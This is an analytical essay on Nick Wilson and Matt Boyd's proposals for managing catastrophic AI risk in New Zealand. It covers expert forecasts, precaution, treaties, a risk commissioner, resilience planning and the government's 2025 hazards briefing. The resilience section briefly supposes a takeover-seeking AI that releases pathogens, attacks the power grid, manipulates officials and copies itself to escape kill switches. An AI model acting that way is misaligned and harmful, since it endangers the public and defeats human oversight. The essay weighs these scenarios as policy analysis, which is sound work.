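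The 2022 forecasts allow a rough version of the test that Boyd and Wilson applied to existential risks in 2023. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI before the end of 2030 at one in a million, which in a country of five million people means five expected deaths over about eight years, or less than one a year. The AI experts put the chance at one in 5,000, which means about 125 expected deaths a year, far more than natural hazards usually kill in New Zealand. Over this short period, AI could rank near the top of the list of risks or barely belong on it, depending on which group the government believes. Over the period to 2050, even the superforecasters' figure gives more than 50 expected deaths a year.

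### Probabilities without cases

The probability of an AI catastrophe and the value of precautions against it are equally hard to estimate because none has happened yet. A table may list figures that experts agreed on after discussion alongside figures based on past cases, but these are different kinds of estimate. Boyd and Wilson conceded in 2018 that accurate probabilities for many such events may never be available. They took this partly as an argument for general resilience, which is useful whichever disaster occurs.

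By 2023, Boyd and Wilson had also replied that governments already rank hazards using very unreliable numbers. They cited Switzerland's estimates of the annual chance of a severe solar storm, which fell from one in 80 in 2015 to one in 1,700 in 2020. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a study connected with forecasts of sea-level rise, notes that risk analysts have relied on expert judgement for over 50 years in nuclear safety, public health and other fields, because rare disasters never supply enough data.

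This is a good answer to anyone who would leave AI off the list for lack of data, but a weaker defence of any particular ranking. Researchers can keep improving their estimates of solar storm risk because the storms leave traces in tree rings, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes to examine. The best available check is whether forecasters have been right about smaller things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions with outcomes by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, so it gives a ministry no reason to prefer either group's view of AI.

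### Values in the method

Cremer and Kemp object that studies of existential risk often contain unstated moral views. They mainly criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, in which a future of vast, technologically enhanced populations is valuable and failing to reach it is therefore a catastrophe. On some versions, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would be an existential disaster, like nuclear extinction. They add that such values affect policy. Ord, for example, recommended research into safe AGI when he could have recommended delaying or stopping AGI.

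Little of this applies directly to Wilson. He and Boyd have based their arguments on the lives of people alive today. Boyd, speaking for himself, told Cremer and Kemp that he had never been drawn to strong longtermism and saw extinction as the extreme case of ordinary public-health risk. Boyd also welcomed their point about hidden assumptions.

But the 2018 calculation also involves moral choices. It values a year of life at average economic output, and it multiplies harm by probability, so a small chance of losing everyone can outweigh a near-certainty of losing thousands. Boyd says he often prefers a maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule ignores probability, so extinction by AI would rank level with extinction by asteroid. Defining existential risk to include the end of organised civilisation also involves a judgement, since Cremer and Kemp doubt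 that everyone would put a permanent return to life without farming in the same class as extinction.

Boyd and Wilson want to make the assumptions public and let people debate them. In 2023 they proposed a free online tool to support this, with parts for experts and parts for everyone else. People would examine the assumptions first, then the evidence, and only then decide which risks deserve funding. Cremer and Kemp want much the same thing. Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025) reported in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* that most New Zealanders surveyed wanted planning for such threats, although a person could hold any of the four positions on future lives and still want this.

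Deliberation can settle only part of the dispute about AI. The result in the table of life-years changes about elevenfold depending on whose lives are counted and at what discount. The two groups of forecasters differed 200-fold on the chance of extinction by 2030. A citizens' jury is well placed to decide whether unborn people matter, but it cannot tell which forecast is more accurate, and members of the public may be especially easy to sway on questions of probability. When the Institute asked them for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude.

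## What he asks governments to do about AI

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while forecasters still disagree widely about the danger. One approach is the precautionary principle, which Federspiel and colleagues invoked. It has a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, uncertainty is no reason to wait, so a government might fund research or strengthen its defences while evidence is still coming in. Under the strong version, people must stop a risky activity until someone has shown it is safe. Drug regulation works roughly like this, since a company can't sell a new medicine until trials have given good evidence that it is safe.

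Wilson's proposals all fit the weak version. In 2020 Boyd and Wilson wrote that if a harm could be very great and a solution is possible, a government should put some resources into addressing it even when the probability is low. They wanted to start early because international action is slow. Countries signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but climate change was still far from solved. They didn't trust AI developers' own ethics policies and thought legislation was needed. They had modest laws in mind, under which a government might regulate certain technologies, certify developers, and ban particular practices such as machines impersonating humans.

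None of Wilson's articles and commentaries on AI from 2017 to 2026 supports a pause in AI development or a ban on AGI, whereas Federspiel and colleagues called for a moratorium. The call for action that Wilson and colleagues cited in August 2025 was a one-sentence statement that the world should treat extinction by AI as a priority, with no request to stop development. Wilson is also willing to use AI. In September 2025, Kerr and colleagues disclosed that they had used ChatGPT to condense their journal article into the basis for a commentary on catastrophic risks, including rogue AI.

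Better cyber-security looks like a small response to the August 2025 warning that AI might eventually take control of human societies, and Wilson has not explained why he doesn't ask for more. Perhaps he thinks a pause is unrealistic. New Zealand has no company building the most advanced models, so a ban there would stop almost nothing, and a worldwide ban would need the agreement of the United States and China.

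### Treaties and a global panel

In 2017 Boyd and Wilson suggested five actions: research the risks, inform the public, produce clear policy recommendations, take a global lead, and maintain a vision of New Zealand as an equal society with truthful information. Taking a global lead meant supporting a single international body on AI, for which they offered two models without choosing between them. One was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments but has no power over them. The other was the economist William Nordhaus's idea of a climate club, whose members cut emissions and put tariffs on goods from countries that refuse to join. A similar club for AI could put pressure on countries that ignored AI safety.

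By 2020 they favoured New Zealand joining an international AI panel that France and Canada were setting up. It launched that June as the Global Partnership on AI, with New Zealand as a founding member. They also wanted governments to speed up safety research and to send officials to work at places such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI. The advice about placements is now dated, because the institute closed in 2024 and OpenAI has become one of the companies a government would want independent advice about.

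In the August 2025 commentary, Wilson and colleagues go further and ask New Zealand to work with "like-minded countries" on treaties to govern AI and reduce the biological risks that come with it. They also call for a stronger bioweapons convention. Treaties are the most important item on Wilson's list because they are the only one that might restrain the companies building advanced AI. They are also the vaguest item, since Wilson and colleagues do not say what an AI treaty should forbid or how to bring in the countries that matter most. Boyd and Wilson had reported in 2020 that Russia and the United States were still resisting a much narrower request, a requirement for human control of autonomous weapons.

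Boyd and Wilson think New Zealand can lead because it has led before, on nuclear weapons and with the Christchurch Call, an agreement it launched in 2019 to curb terrorist content online. The nuclear example is less encouraging than it looks because New Zealand could keep nuclear-armed ships out of its harbours without anyone's permission, but has no such control over AI that companies train overseas and sell online. Boyd and Wilson acknowledged in 2017 that regulation in one country would not prevent abuse across borders.

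### The surveillance problem

An agreement to restrict dangerous AI would need some way to detect violations. In a 2020 article, Boyd and Wilson feared mass surveillance, partly because people without privacy find it harder to form activist groups or blow the whistle on an employer. But they later suggested in the article that "some degree of intrusive surveillance" might be needed to find and eliminate serious threats, for instance in military AI and biotechnology. They called this ironic but did not discuss it further.

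The suggestion draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has asked what would happen if a new technology made mass destruction fairly easy. He thinks stabilising such a world might take much more preventive policing and global governance. Boyd and Wilson used their example of five scientists causing a biological disaster from one laboratory to illustrate his point.

Their two positions are compatible if the monitoring stays narrow. Inspectors could check large data centres and the companies that sell synthetic DNA without reading anybody's messages. But five people in a laboratory are much harder to find than a data centre, and a state that wanted to be sure of finding them would have to watch many innocent people. Boyd and Wilson made human rights the benchmark for every measure against AI risk, which would rule out the worst abuses. They did not say who should do the monitoring or who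 would oversee it.

They could have drawn on public health here. Doctors must report certain infections to the authorities, under laws that limit what officials can do with the information. In 2025, Wilson and colleagues recommended testing sewage for early warning of new diseases. This is even less intrusive, because a sample covers a whole town and need not identify anyone.

### Someone to take charge

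When Boyd and Wilson wrote in 2020, it was unclear who in New Zealand's government was responsible for anticipating AI catastrophes. They proposed a specialist unit, perhaps in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet or the foreign ministry, staffed by AI engineers, biotechnologists, historians, social scientists and ethicists. The unit would estimate how likely and harmful each risk was, watch for warning signs, and run exercises to find gaps in the law. They suggested spending 0.01% of gross domestic product, about NZ$25 million in the first year, on analysing AI and other catastrophic risks.

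That is about NZ$5 for each New Zealander, and roughly a thousandth of the NZ$26 billion ceiling that Boyd and Wilson calculated in 2018. They compared it to insurance. The comparison is generous because insurance pays out after a disaster, whereas a report protects nobody until a minister acts on it. But the report is a sensible first step for a government that doesn't know which risks to worry about, and it is cheap enough to be worth doing even if the more sceptical forecasts are right.

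Wilson and his colleagues later proposed moving responsibility for extreme risks away from ministers. Boyd and Wilson (2021) argued in *Policy Quarterly* for an apolitical, transparent and accountable central body. In February 2023 Wilson and colleagues suggested a Parliamentary Commissioner for Extreme Risks. New Zealand already has a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, who reports to Parliament. Boyd and Wilson gave their reason in November 2025, writing that governments think in short electoral cycles, so long-term planning needs an institution that elections can't easily disturb.

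A commissioner could embarrass a government that ignored AI, but could not regulate a company or sign a treaty. AI might also get too little attention. The 2020 unit was to have AI specialists at its centre, whereas a commissioner for all extreme risks would have a small staff that also had to cover volcanoes, pandemics, wars and solar storms.

### How far resilience would help

Wilson wants New Zealand to be able to cope if prevention fails. In August 2025 he and his colleagues asked for protection against cyber-attacks and AI-generated misinformation. For engineered pandemics, they wanted the country to be able to close its border quickly, and suggested protective equipment for essential workers, such as those who supply food and run the electricity grid. Three months later, Boyd and Wilson also recommended human oversight of critical systems, with "kill switches", and modular designs in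 which one failure does not bring down everything else. They wanted what they call Plan B infrastructure as well, meaning basic local supplies of food, fuel and communications for when the main systems stop. How much these measures would help depends on what the AI does.

The border-closure plan would help most in a pandemic engineered using AI, because a closed border keeps a virus out whoever designed it. *Building New Zealand’s Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025), from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, cites modelling in which a highly infectious and virulent disease kills 375,000 to 450,000 New Zealanders if nobody intervenes. It is the final version of a briefing that Wilson and colleagues criticised in draft. If the disease got in, most people could stay at home while workers in protective equipment kept the food and power coming. The plan's weak point is timing,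 because a virus that spread for weeks before causing symptoms could arrive before anyone thought of closing the border. Sewage testing might shorten the delay, since it can read all the genetic material in a sample and may pick up a disease that nobody was looking for.

Good security might prevent a cyber-attack on the power grid from doing any damage, and batteries would cover a short outage. The final briefing reports that officials are investigating whether the Northland region could run on local supply for up to three days. A long outage would be much worse, especially if the attackers also took down telephones and electronic payments, or wrecked equipment that New Zealand would have to import. A kill switch solves only part of the problem, because someone still has to run the grid by hand after switching off the AI. Boyd and Wilson were already worried in 2017 that people would forget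 how to do such work.

If AI led to a nuclear war, for example through a false warning that misled a commander, New Zealand would suffer mainly from a collapse in trade and perhaps a nuclear winter. Border closures and protective equipment would help little. Locally made fuel and frost-resistant crops, the part of resilience that Wilson and Boyd have studied most, could prevent a famine. These measures would do almost nothing for people in the countries under attack, so prevention matters far more for them. Wilson asks governments to take nuclear weapons off high alert, which would make a war by mistake less likely whether or not AI was involved.

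Resilience would probably fail against a capable AI that was trying to take over, because the AI, unlike a volcano, could adapt to people's preparations. It could release a second pathogen after New Zealand had contained the first, attack the grid during the lockdown, and talk an official into reopening the border. A kill switch would not stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere. New Zealand's remoteness makes it a good refuge from many disasters, but it might only delay an AI that was looking for survivors. Resilience could still matter if the AI were weaker and depended on people for electricity and repairs, because delay would give other countries time to shut it down. Otherwise nearly everything depends on prevention, where Wilson's proposals are least specific.

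Boyd, speaking for himself, gave a partial answer in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that "many (most?)" routes from AI to extinction seem to pass through other catastrophes, such as a pandemic, a great-power war or the failure of food production. He therefore suggested putting more effort into those dangers, instead of putting every resource into "solving AI", in case that fails. He also thinks advocates should talk about catastrophes that kill 1% of people, since governments care about those and talk of extinction puts too many people off.

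This is a good argument when AI starts a disaster and then plays no further part, as in the nuclear case. Food and fuel would be useful whatever caused the war. The argument is weaker when the AI remains active, because people who survived a pandemic would still face the AI that released it. Boyd's question mark also suggests that he was giving an impression of the routes and had not counted them. Wilson and Boyd made a more general version of the argument in the November 2025 article, writing that global catastrophes tend to cut off goods and services, so many protective measures work against several catastrophes.

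### What the public wants

Planning of the kind Wilson wants has some public support. In July 2024 he, Kerr and Boyd surveyed 1,012 New Zealand adults, and they published the results in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. They weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, education and ethnicity. They found that 66% wanted the government to develop specific plans for catastrophic risks, and 60% wanted a dedicated commission or agency to monitor and report on them. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. The margin of error was three or four percentage points.

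Support did not differ much between left and right, which is unusual for a public-health question and could help a policy outlast a change of government. Support rose with age, education, income and, most consistently, trust in scientists. Kerr and colleagues therefore suggested that iwi (Māori tribal) leaders, community representatives and politicians might be better messengers for people who distrust scientists.

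The survey provides very little evidence about public views on AI. According to the University of Otago, the examples for the question on plans were a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere and the release of an engineered disease. Rogue AI was mentioned only in the question on an agency, alongside bioweapons and nuclear war, so someone who feared nuclear war but thought rogue AI was nonsense could easily have said yes. The results also don't measure how much people would pay, or what they would give up, for either proposal. And an agency that monitors and reports has far less power than one that can restrict AI. A question about AI alone that included a price would be a much better test.

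### What the government has done

The government published its final hazards briefing in November 2025, and a parliamentary committee examined it in February 2026, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Boyd and Wilson (2026), in *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing*, called it "substantially better" than the draft. The final version discusses how a huge eruption could cool the whole planet, which was one of the four omissions that Wilson and colleagues had complained about. It also pays more attention to basic needs and public deliberation, and lists 25 national risks. Boyd and Wilson had asked for most of this in a submission, but other people made submissions too, and it is hard to know which ones led to the changes.

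Wilson got much less on AI. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet presents AI chiefly as a tool that can detect small earthquakes, forecast tsunamis and help rescuers hear people under rubble. The list of national risks has an entry on the "adoption or misuse" of emerging technologies, but the entry doesn't mention loss of control. The word "adoption" could cover accidents, but both of the entry's AI examples, automated cyber-attacks and disinformation, involve people using AI to do harm.

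Part of the problem is that officials divide risks into hazards, which nobody intends, and national security threats, which are malicious. They limited the briefing to hazards and classed AI as a threat. An AI that escapes control without anyone intending harm fits neither category well. In their 2026 post, Boyd and Wilson complained more generally that many risks are neither natural hazards nor malicious threats. They also pointed out that the list gives no likelihoods, scenarios or plans, and again asked for an independent commissioner.

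Officials accept weak precaution for natural hazards. They wrote that evidence about which protective measures work is often lacking, but that "this uncertainty should not prevent action". They have not applied the same reasoning to an AI catastrophe. The government's July 2025 national AI strategy is mainly about getting businesses to adopt AI, and it relies on existing law.

By September 2026, heads of AI companies were calling for international cooperation to slow AI development, which is more than Wilson has ever asked for. *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) reports the reaction of Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in AI at Victoria University of Wellington. Lensen would "love to see" a global agreement but finds it hard to imagine given current world politics. He said the agreement to protect the ozone layer succeeded because there was a clear alternative to the harmful chemicals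 and acting cost much less. He suggested that New Zealand join with other middle powers, which is close to Wilson's advice about like-minded countries.

Lensen wants New Zealand to have a national AI institute like those in Australia and elsewhere. It would oversee how New Zealanders use AI and prepare for its harms, from those already happening to existential ones. The institute resembles the unit that Boyd and Wilson proposed in 2020, but it would also address everyday harms and help govern AI as well as study it. Its work on everyday harms would be useful even if no catastrophe ever came, which might make the institute easier to fund. Lensen acknowledged that it could not control what companies build overseas, but he thinks stronger governance at home would get New Zealand into the international discussions where countries might agree on limits.
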